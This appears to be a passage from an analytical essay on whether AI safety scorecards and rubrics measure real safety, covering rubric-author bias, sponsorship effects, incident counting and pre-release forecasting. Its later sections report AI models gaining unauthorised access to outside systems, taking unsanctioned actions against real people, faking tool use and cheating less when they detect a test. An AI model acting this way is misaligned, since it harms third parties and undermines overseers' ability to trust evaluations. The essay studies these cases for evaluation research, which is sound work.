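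### An index as a checklist

A defender of these indices can reply that they were never supposed to measure a hidden property. Statisticians distinguish between *reflective* and *formative* indices. In a reflective index, the construct causes the item scores:

item score = loading × construct + error

where the loading is how strongly the item depends on the construct. In a questionnaire on anxiety, for instance, an anxious person tends to report both poor sleep and constant worry. In a formative index, the items make up the total:

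index = weight 1 × item 1 + weight 2 × item 2 + …

A consumer price index is formative. It combines the prices of bread, rent and other things, and it would still be a good index if bread got cheaper while rent rose.

The items in a reflective index should correlate because they share a cause, but the items in a formative index need not, so a low Cronbach's alpha doesn't count against a formative index. A company's whistleblowing policy may have little to do with its watermarks on AI-generated images, but an index of good practice can reasonably include both. If an index is read as formative, differences between companies' scores are real differences in compliance, provided that the graders scored the items accurately. Stelling and colleagues' index fits the formative description well because it has a fixed list of commitments with published weights.

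The defence works less well for the AI Safety Index. In a formative index, the weights are part of the definition, so changing them makes a different index. The institute's reviewers each choose their own weights within a domain and don't publish them, so nobody outside the panel can tell exactly what the total combines.

The equal weights between domains are public, but they also need a justification. If Current Harms counted for half of the total instead of a sixth, and the other domains split the rest equally, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would both overtake Meta. A reader mainly worried about present-day harm might prefer that weighting, while one more concerned about future catastrophic risks might give most of the weight to Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies got an F.

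### Words, numbers and pressure

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, listed actions that companies could take and weighted each by its importance and how much it revealed. On its home page, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the scores and weights largely judgement calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers."

Readers objected to the numbers when Stein-Perlman announced a new version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. One asked why the site had so many numbers if its author didn't feel good about them, and another asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the parts worth reading, which were usually those where scores varied most or were especially high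 or low.

A spread of scores is useful when a reader sees that two companies differ greatly on one row and clicks on it to read the evidence. The scores don't need an exact meaning for this, because the reader's conclusion comes from the evidence. But people who see only the ranking in a news story don't get that benefit.

Indices can also be used to put pressure on companies. In a summary of its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A spread of scores is useful for this purpose because it shows which companies lag behind and that others have done better. The index's items have to be worth doing, and companies have to respond by improving their practices, but the index doesn't have to measure an underlying level of safety.

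Meta's survey response is a small example of what such pressure might achieve. In December 2025, the institute recommended that Meta complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. The index may not have been the reason, and answering a survey is one of the easiest ways to improve a grade. Over the same period, according to the institute, the four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. If pressure mostly changes what is easy to document, scores could rise without much effect on risk.

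The defenders' reply therefore justifies saying that Anthropic meets more of the institute's standards than Mistral does. Some readers go further, including Krishan (2026), who called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" because it ranked first. That article, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, was about the company's reported connection to a deadly military strike. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

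To conclude that one company is safer than another, a reader needs evidence that the practices on the checklist reduce harm and that the companies follow them. A whistleblowing policy could reduce harm if it leads an employee to report a dangerous model before its release. If employees don't trust the policy enough to use it, the company still gets much of the credit for a policy that doesn't reduce harm.

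## Rubrics written by the maker of one of the systems scored

The Future of Life Institute doesn't develop AI, so it never has to grade itself in its index. Many other rubrics come from people who built one of the systems being scored, or who sell something related to the scores. If the builders' own system comes first, its lead may show only that they designed the rubric and the system around the same ideas.

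Suppose ten items matter equally for the safety of an AI agent. Product A meets items 1 to 6 and product B meets items 5 to 10. Each maker publishes a rubric of the six items its own product meets.

| Rubric | Product A | Product B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–6, chosen by A's maker | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Items 5–10, chosen by B's maker | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| All ten items | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The makers' rubrics have the same spread but rank the products in opposite orders. Every score is accurate, and scoring the products again would give the same results, so a reliability check would find nothing wrong.

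An author who picked six of the ten items at random would rarely get such a gap. Of the 210 possible choices, only two separate the products by four points, and 52 give a tie. But the makers needn't be dishonest to end up with those two rubrics. A company that thinks items 1 to 6 matter most will build them into its product and then write them into its rubric.

Even with all ten items, A's maker has other ways to break the tie:

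- **Weights.** Counting items 1 to 4 double gives A 10 points out of 14 and B 6.
- **Thresholds.** If no product can pass without item 3, A passes and B fails.
- **Rivals.** The maker can leave B out and compare A with a weaker product, or test B with its safety features switched off.
- **Evidence.** A's maker can check its own internal logs but may have only public documents for B. If those documents don't mention two of B's precautions, B drops to 4.
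- **Judge.** A's engineers, or an AI judge following their instructions, may recognise a precaution more easily when it works the way theirs does.

### A framework tested in its authors' own simulation

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, which claims "strong discriminant validity" for its four-level maturity model, combines several of these choices. It proposes a framework for governing hospitals' AI agents, called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM). The same three researchers wrote the framework, the maturity model and the simulation that tests it. The simulation compares UALM with no governance, with a simple register of agents, and with "NIST RMF-Lite", the researchers' own version of a general risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

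The simulation works as follows:

1. Three imaginary hospitals start with 4, 10 and 22 agents and add more over six months.
2. Problems occur at random. For example, each agent has a base chance of 8% per month of drifting outside its approved role.
3. The governance method catches some of the problems. The researchers assume detection rates of 78–92% for UALM and 25–50% for NIST RMF-Lite.
4. The program calculates seven measures of governance. A hospital reaches Level 2 only if it meets the thresholds for all seven.

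The researchers ran this 1,000 times for each combination of hospital and method. With UALM, the hospitals reached Level 2 in 18.5% to 21.1% of runs. They never reached it with any other method. The researchers conclude that the maturity model can distinguish between governance approaches.

The assumptions in step 3 largely decide this result. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the rates at which agents drift undetected are

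UALM: 0.08 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.012 per agent per month

NIST RMF-Lite: 0.08 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.050 per agent per month

Swapping the detection rates would reverse the advantage. The researchers also assumed that the rival methods would become less effective than UALM over the six months, which widens the gap.

The position of the thresholds matters too. The table gives average results for the medium-sized hospital in the last month.

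| Measure | UALM | NIST RMF-Lite | Level 2 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | 89.4% | 76.5% | at least 80% |
| Time to revoke an agent's credentials | 3.1 days | 15.5 days | at most 14 days |
| Agents' tool calls logged | 86.5% | 54.9% | at least 60% |
| Agents running without an owner | 6.4% | 12.4% | at most 10% |
| Workflows limited to necessary patient data | 71.7% | 40.5% | at least 60% |
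| Agents outside their approved set-up | 14.6% | 27.3% | at most 15% |
| Incidents per agent per month | 0.12 | 0.24 | at most 0.10 |

Six of the seven thresholds fall between the two averages. The paper attributes three thresholds to experts and two to regulatory expectations, and labels the other two "simulation parameter" and "assumption". Nothing in it suggests that the researchers picked the thresholds after seeing the results, but a threshold between the averages turns a difference in detection rates into a difference in levels.

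The reasoning is therefore circular. The researchers assume that UALM governs agents better, the simulation turns that assumption into better results on measures such as the incident rate, and the maturity model awards levels based on those measures. They then treat the higher level as evidence that the maturity model works. A known-groups test would need hospitals that someone else had already found to be well or badly governed. The simulation does show that the levels respond to their inputs as intended, which is a useful check on the design.

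The paper also reports that all 105 statistical comparisons were significant at p < 0.001. This adds little, because almost any difference built into a simulation becomes significant with enough runs. The researchers say they rely more on the size of the differences, but the sizes come from the same assumptions.

The researchers acknowledge that no data exist yet from hospitals using UALM, and that the results are "model-based projections rather than observed performance". They varied how often problems occurred and how fast the number of agents grew, and UALM still cut incidents by 56% in the worst case compared with no governance. They also modelled failures of UALM's central control system, during which incidents rose about 2.8 times.

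However, none of these tests changed the rivals' detection rates. A separate test suggests how much those rates could matter. When UALM's own effectiveness stalled at 74% instead of reaching 97%, incidents rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. A more informative test would raise NIST RMF-Lite's detection rates until the ranking changed, then check whether real hospitals could achieve those rates.

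### Other authors who score their own work

*The CASE Framework* describes another maturity model for AI agents that relies on a simulation to link higher levels with fewer incidents. The paper instead applies its own model to 35 real deployments, using public information, and places all 35 in the lowest band. This lack of spread depends on choices made in designing the index, as a spread would. The index gives most of the weight to the weakest of four layers of governance. One layer covers how multiple agents interact, and none of the 22 tools the paper reviews covers it fully. A low score on that layer pulls down the whole index, however good the other three are.

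*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) claims less for a similar exercise. The maturity model grades whether an organisation's records are good enough to reconstruct an AI agent's decision. Solozobov tried it on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents. The completeness of the records ranged from 53.6% to 100%, which Solozobov calls "implementation behaviour, not external validation".

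Authors can also look for evidence outside their own rubric. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) evaluated a system in which an AI agent drafts software design documents for a large company. Klatt also built the system. The AI-drafted documents averaged 89% on the researchers' rubric, while older, manually written ones averaged 58%. Part of the gain came from building the system to meet the rubric. For instance, the older documents scored only 41% for recording design decisions, so the new template made that section compulsory.

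Klatt and colleagues acknowledge the risk of designing their system to fit their own rubric. They interviewed 13 practitioners, leaving out Klatt, a company supervisor and the person who wrote the test document. Eleven of the 13 rejected AI-drafted documents that no human had reviewed. Their trust depended partly on whether the design was sound, which the rubric didn't measure.

### Scorecards from companies with something to sell

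Some public scorecards for AI models come from companies that sell security testing. These companies usually don't make the models, so they may have no reason to favour one developer, but low scores for everyone could bring them customers. That interest is a good reason to examine a scorecard's method, but it isn't evidence that the scores are wrong.

*Introducing Lamb-Bench* (Zabihi, 2025) presents a safety test from Superagent, a company Zabihi co-founded. The test scores 24 models on resistance to malicious prompts, protection of private data and factual accuracy, and averages the three percentages. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, at 87%. Zabihi concludes that businesses can't rely on a model alone and offers them custom tests for their own agents. Zabihi is open about the commercial purpose, which is to help companies prove to buyers that their AI products are safe.

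The post gives all three scores for the ten highest-ranked models, so readers can try other weights. A buyer interested only in security might leave out factual accuracy. Among the ten, GPT-5 would then fall from second to fifth and GPT-4o mini would rise from seventh to second, while GPT-4o would stay first. The gap between the best and worst would grow from 10 points to 17. Zabihi doesn't say how many tests each percentage is based on, so it's hard to know which of the smaller gaps are noise.

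The security company Snyk gives more detail about its scoring. Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, explain how an AI attacker repeatedly tries to make an agent do something harmful. For each harmful goal, the score is

risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × attack success rate, 1) × impact / 9

rounded up to a whole number. Snyk rates the impact from 0 to 9. Because of the cap, any success rate of 40% or more counts as the maximum. If the impact is 9, success rates of 10% and 20% give scores of 250 and 500, while rates of 50% and 90% both give 1,000. The reason for the cap is that an attacker can keep trying, so differences at low rates matter more to a defender. This is a sensible choice, but it also determines which models look different.

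Hofer and colleagues say a stronger attacker could raise the scores. They expect the order of the models to hold as long as all face the same attacker and tasks. A different attacker could still change the order, for instance by using a technique that only some models resist. Hofer and colleagues plan to add uncertainty estimates. Without these estimates, readers can't tell whether the gap between GPT 5.6 Terra (83) and GPT 5.5 (92) in an August 2026 snapshot is real.

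RiskRubric belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. According to *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), the scorecard began with letter grades for more than 40 models, each based on over 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial prompts. The grades were free, and detailed test logs were to follow.

Catteddu (2026) announced new weights in *RiskRubric Updates*. The Alliance dropped "Reputation", which counted for 5% of the total, because it mixed a company's track record with its model's behaviour. It added "Excessive Agency", which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope, at 16%. Suppose a model scores 100 on reputation, 40 on excessive agency and 80 on everything else. Its total falls from 81 to about 74, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

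The update also lets several outside organisations run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. They must keep their raw results for audit and disclose when they score their own product or an affiliate's. Disclosure lets readers treat such a score with caution, but testers can still score their own products. RiskRubric will publish a confidence index based on how many organisations tested a system. Agreement between them would be evidence that the scoring is consistent, but little evidence that the items are well chosen, because they all use the Alliance's rubric.

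### Measured effects of authorship and sponsorship

Researchers in other fields have measured how much an author's stake matters. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies by the designers of risk assessment tools with studies by independent researchers. It covered nine tools commonly used to judge whether psychiatric patients and prisoners will become violent or offend again, and combined 104 samples totaling 30,165 people.

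Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds that an offender was rated higher-risk / odds that a non-offender was

The odds ratio was 6.22 in designers' studies (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool gives a higher-risk rating to 75% of the people who later offend and a third of those who don't, the odds of that rating are 3 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the ratio is 6. If it gives that rating to only 60% of the people who later offend, and still to a third of the others, the ratio is 3.

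The evidence for this gap is weaker than it appears from the two figures. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The gap was no longer statistically significant when Singh and colleagues grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk instead of high risk. It was borderline (p = 0.08) after they allowed for the type of offence, ethnicity and age. Designers also tended to study different tools. Half of their samples used tools that guide a clinician's judgement, compared with 28% of the independent samples, and tools of this kind did better in independent studies too.

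Singh and colleagues also looked for disclosures. In 25 of the studies, an author had designed or translated the tool being tested. None of the 25 published a statement saying so, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare such interests.

Drug trials are a closer parallel to a company comparing its product with a rival's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded comparisons of antipsychotic drugs. Two doctors read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses hidden and judged which drug each abstract favoured. They judged that 27 of the 30 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. In the paper's table of results by sponsor, all five trials funded by Eli Lilly favoured its drug olanzapine over Janssen's risperidone, while three of the four funded by Janssen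 favoured risperidone.

The choice of doses may explain some of this. Competitors' trials often allowed up to 10 or 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 mg caused more side effects without working better. Janssen's own trials used 2 to 6 mg. Heres and colleagues also found abstracts that gave more detail about results favourable to the sponsor. They describe most of the problems as subtle and say they can't prove that any of them changed a trial's outcome.

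The size of the sponsorship effect varies. *Relationship between drug company funding and outcomes of clinical psychiatric research* reports favourable results in 78% of studies funded by the drug's maker, 48% of those without industry funding and 28% of those funded by a competitor. *The effect of study sponsorship on a systematically evaluated body of evidence* reports only a modest effect in direct comparisons of a common type of antidepressant.

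Stricter methods can remove much of the sponsors' advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, by some of the same researchers who reported the 90% figure, used an outcome measure chosen in advance and included only blinded trials. Across 78 studies, leaving out those funded by drug companies didn't change the results. Two trials paid for by the maker of aripiprazole showed that olanzapine worked better. The two reviews cover different trials, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the sponsors' advantage came from which results they chose to emphasise.

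### What designers know

The best defence of in-house rubrics is that designers know the field. A designer who has seen retired agents keep their passwords will build a system that revokes those passwords, and will also know to include a rubric item on revocation, which an outsider might not think of.

Designers may also run a fairer test of their own product because they know how to use it. In the violence studies, they may have trained raters better and followed the manual more closely. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but studies reported training for only 36% of the samples. Heres and colleagues note that company-funded trials often used better methods than independent ones, partly because companies know their drugs well.

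This expertise is a reason to involve designers, but not to give one of them control of the whole comparison. Heres and colleagues suggest asking a competitor which dose of its drug to use. For AI products, each maker could set up its own product and nominate rubric items. If the makers of A and B each nominated six, the combined rubric would have ten different items and the products would tie. An outsider would need to limit and check the nominations, because otherwise a maker could split one favourable item into three.

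### Safeguards

Most of the usual safeguards fail to correct A's six-item rubric. Setting the items before scoring stops an author from dropping inconvenient ones later, but A's maker already knows which items its product meets. Having outsiders set the items, as in the 78-study review, helps more. Blind scoring prevents a rater from favouring A on items that call for judgement, but it makes no difference here because the scores are already accurate.

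Trying other weights doesn't help either. A meets all six items in the rubric, so it gets 100% whatever the weights, and B can't score higher. Reweighting affects only items already in the rubric, which omits the four that only B meets.

Having an outsider write the rubric addresses the choice of items more directly, though it doesn't guarantee good measurement. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a bank's innovation lab rated ten products for building AI agents. The bank was a potential buyer and wrote its own rubric of nine qualities, such as memory and planning. The products fell into three tiers, which stayed the same under two other sets of weights.

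But Cronbach's alpha was 0.98, and eight of the nine qualities correlated at 0.93 or higher with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good sales demonstration raised a product's scores on every quality. This would also explain why the weights hardly mattered. If the products rank in the same order on nearly every quality, they will also rank in that order on almost any average of the qualities. Ali and colleagues recommend asking for separate evidence for each quality and having specialists score the qualities in separate sessions.

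A rubric's author can also leave their own product out of the comparison. A's maker could then no longer use its own rubric to claim first place, but it could still publish B's score of 2 out of 6, and the rubric would still favour any other product that resembles A. If the maker wants A in the comparison, someone else could score A on items that the maker didn't choose.

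## Checking scores against real AI incidents

A rubric's author can choose the items, weights and rivals but has much less control over what happens afterwards. If highly rated agents go on to cause fewer incidents than poorly rated ones doing similar work, their scores have some criterion validity, whoever wrote the rubric. A study to find this out would go as follows:

1. Publish the scores before the study period begins, with the rubric and the exact versions of the systems, so that nobody can adjust them to fit what happened.
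2. Define the outcome. For agents, it might be any action outside the user's permission that damages or exposes someone else's data. People who haven't seen the scores should decide doubtful cases.
3. Count exposure, meaning the opportunities for an incident. A firm with 30 incidents in 10 million tasks has a rate of 3 per million. One with 10 incidents in 1 million tasks has a rate of 10 per million, although its raw count is lower.
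4. Wait until enough incidents have occurred and come to light.
5. Compare the scores with the incident rates.
6. Check whether the scores predict incidents better than something simpler, such as a firm's size or its models' general capability.

The last step can reverse the conclusion. Suppose safety scores correlate at −0.50 with incident rates, so that higher scores go with fewer incidents. Suppose also that capability correlates at 0.80 with the safety scores and at −0.60 with incident rates. The correlation between scores and incidents among equally capable systems is then

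(−0.50 − 0.80 × −0.60) / √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = −0.02 / 0.48 = −0.04

A buyer who already knew the models' capability would learn almost nothing from these safety scores. Researchers have tested ESG ratings similarly by checking whether they improve forecasts of a company's pollution.

### Crash-test stars and injuries on the road

Car safety ratings have passed a check of this kind. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, crashes new cars in a laboratory and gives them up to five stars. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) compared the stars with injuries in two-car crashes on Swedish roads.

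Cautious drivers may buy safer cars and also crash less violently, which would make the cars look better than they are. Comparing the two cars in the same crash removes much of this problem. For each group of cars, the relative risk is

relative risk = (both drivers injured + only this car's driver injured) / (both drivers injured + only the other driver injured)

If both drivers were injured in 100 crashes, only the five-star car's driver in 60, and only the other driver in 100, the relative risk of injury for the five-star car's driver is 160/200, or 0.8. The researchers also had to allow for weight, because a heavy car protects its own driver partly by increasing the risk to the other driver.

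Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury and a 68% lower risk of death. The last figure is imprecise, with a margin of 32 percentage points either way. Five-star cars were generally newer, so improvements that Euro NCAP didn't test may explain some of the difference. The comparison also can't show whether a car helps its driver avoid crashing.

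The injury data came from police reports, so the carmakers didn't decide which injuries to disclose. An AI study could use this design by giving two models the same tasks, permissions and monitoring. Incident counts that firms publish about themselves don't control for these factors.

### When the outcome is already in the score

Testers speak of *criterion contamination* when knowledge of the outcome has influenced the score, or the reverse. (OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "contamination" for a different problem, in which a model has seen a test's answers in training or can look them up.)

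According to Krishan, the AI Safety Index's reviewers faulted Anthropic over its reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. A researcher who later used that strike as an outcome to test the index would be checking it against something its reviewers already knew about.

A safety score can correlate moderately with firms' incident records just because it includes them. If a score averages six uncorrelated parts with equal variances, and one part is the firm's incident record, the score's correlation with that record is 1/√6, or about 0.41, even if the other five parts are random numbers.

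Counting only incidents that happen after publication removes the direct overlap. But firms with many past incidents may keep having them, so a rubric that includes the past record could predict incidents even if its other items add nothing. The study should therefore also test how well the past incident rate alone predicts later incidents.

### Firms that look harder find more

Suppose two firms have the same exposure, and a rubric that rewards monitoring gives firm A 80 points and firm B 40.

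| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 80 | 40 |
| Incidents that occurred | 20 | 60 |
| Share disclosed | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents disclosed | 18 | 6 |

Suppose firm A scores higher than firm B on a safety rubric. Firm B has three times as many incidents as firm A, but firm A discloses three times as many as firm B. A researcher with only the disclosed figures would conclude that a high score predicts more incidents, even though the rubric ranked the firms correctly. Similarly, in cybersecurity, firms that disclose breaches can score higher than firms that don't.

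Requiring firms to report incidents would help, but only with those they know about. Firm B may have missed most of the other 54. A second, independent search can give an estimate of the total:

estimated total = found by the firm × found by outsiders / found by both

Suppose firm A has found 18 of its own incidents, and outsiders find 10, including nine that A had already found. The estimated total is 18 × 10 / 9 = 20. If firm B has found six of its own, and outsiders find 20, including two of those six, the estimate is 6 × 20 / 2 = 60. Ecologists use this method to count fish. In practice, the estimate for B would be rough because only two incidents were found by both searches. It would also be too low if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous incidents.

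### Nine companies are too few

Even if everyone knew the true incident rates of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, a study of them could detect only a very strong relation. The usual test of a correlation r among n companies calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With nine companies, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 (t ≥ 2.36) to be significant at the 5% level. The true correlation has to be about 0.8 for an 80% chance of getting such a result.

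Few safety scores could meet that standard. In the earlier example, random error limited the correlation between a safety score and yearly incident counts to 0.63. Even if random error were the score's only flaw, a study of nine companies would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the correlation.

A true correlation of 0.4 would be useful to an insurer, but the study would detect it only about one time in five. When it did, the published correlation would be at least 0.67, a large exaggeration. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 companies. Scoring 47 models from the nine companies wouldn't be equivalent, because models from one company share training methods, safeguards and customers. The Swedish study could be precise because it counted thousands of crashes and didn't have to treat each carmaker as a single case.

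### What the 2026 disclosures count

Public collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they miss incidents that never reach the press, and they seldom include the usage figures needed to calculate a rate. News reports often name a product without the model version, so a researcher can't match the incident to a score. No published study appears to have compared an AI safety scorecard with later incident rates.

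Companies' own disclosures are more detailed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic came across that set while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

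Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, as a large overlap between two searches of firm A would be, though both of Anthropic's searches relied on AI and may have missed the same incidents.

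The incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million. Four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million, some 2,500 times lower, for nearly the same incidents. Neither figure is a good estimate of risk, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet after it had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The right denominator would be the number of runs with that misconfiguration. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are also weaker evidence than four independent incidents would be.

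For another incident, we know the total number of runs, so we can calculate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 36%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

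It is also unclear how to assign this incident to a company. The model was Anthropic's, but AISI ran the test and chose the set-up. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found similar results in other providers' models, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. If AISI hadn't run a rival's model in that test, the rival would have no such incident on its record.

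Disclosure can also come late. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and became public in August 2026. A study that stopped collecting data in July would have missed it. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count it as one incident, 133 million, or none if there is no evidence of harm.

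OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic's September post contained four. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because Anthropic's four cases are all of one kind, the companies searched different records, and neither count comes with a comparable measure of exposure. A company could also rank better by searching less.

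### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

A developer can avoid some of these problems by comparing tests of a model with that model's own later behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series:

1. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
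2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast rate for each.
4. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they used a method that had been changed after the model's release. Across these forecasts and retrospective ones for two earlier models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is impressive, but a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. The correlation would also be the same if every forecast were three times as high.

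It is more informative to compare the simulation with simpler forecasts, such as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the overall measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in eight. So it was most useful for predicting changes, which a forecast that assumes no change cannot do.

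The results for the other alternative come close to a criterion test of ordinary safety scores. OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include scores on prompts chosen because they had previously led models to misbehave. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, these scores predicted the direction of the change in only seven of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would. The simulation was right in 12 of the 13. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out some predictive value in the system card scores, but these results show no evidence of any.

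The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation software and the software used for real conversations, and say they have since fixed a likely cause.

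Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but neither will count misbehaviour that the grader can't recognise. A simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Outside evaluators usually can't repeat this exercise because companies can't normally share private conversations with them, as OpenAI notes. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance. Anyone could apply the method to several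 companies' models, but the test covered only OpenAI's, and nobody has shown that WildChat predicts as well for others.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety score may fail to predict incidents because models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own earlier runs came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a run was a test.

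The UK's AISI has seen models themselves raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. In its testing for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's score. OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which GPT-5.5 learned that high scores might block its release. Apollo found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected an alignment test, but the model still answered almost every question correctly.

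In other cases recognition does seem to matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Gap | 23 points | 46 points |

The announcement doubled the gap between the models. A scorecard that used obvious tests would have a wider spread, and half of that spread would reflect how the models respond to being tested. The newer model still cheated less without the announcement, so it would deserve its better rank. But the experiment covered one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Both conditions were artificial, so neither column is an estimate of cheating in real use.

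Companies could report how much evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic publishes how often awareness shapes a choice but little about whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. For Mythos 5.2, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

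Suspicion of being tested weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere. Misconduct during a test is harder to dismiss. In the recreated AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

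### A low-risk conclusion and weak evidence for it

Nobody can wait for enough of the worst outcomes to run a criterion study, so companies argue from tests, safeguards and experience instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a case about the company's own models and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR staff reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"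 and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If a method would rate a risk "low" whether it was low or high, its "low" rating is little evidence that the risk is low, even if the rating is right. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review itself as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

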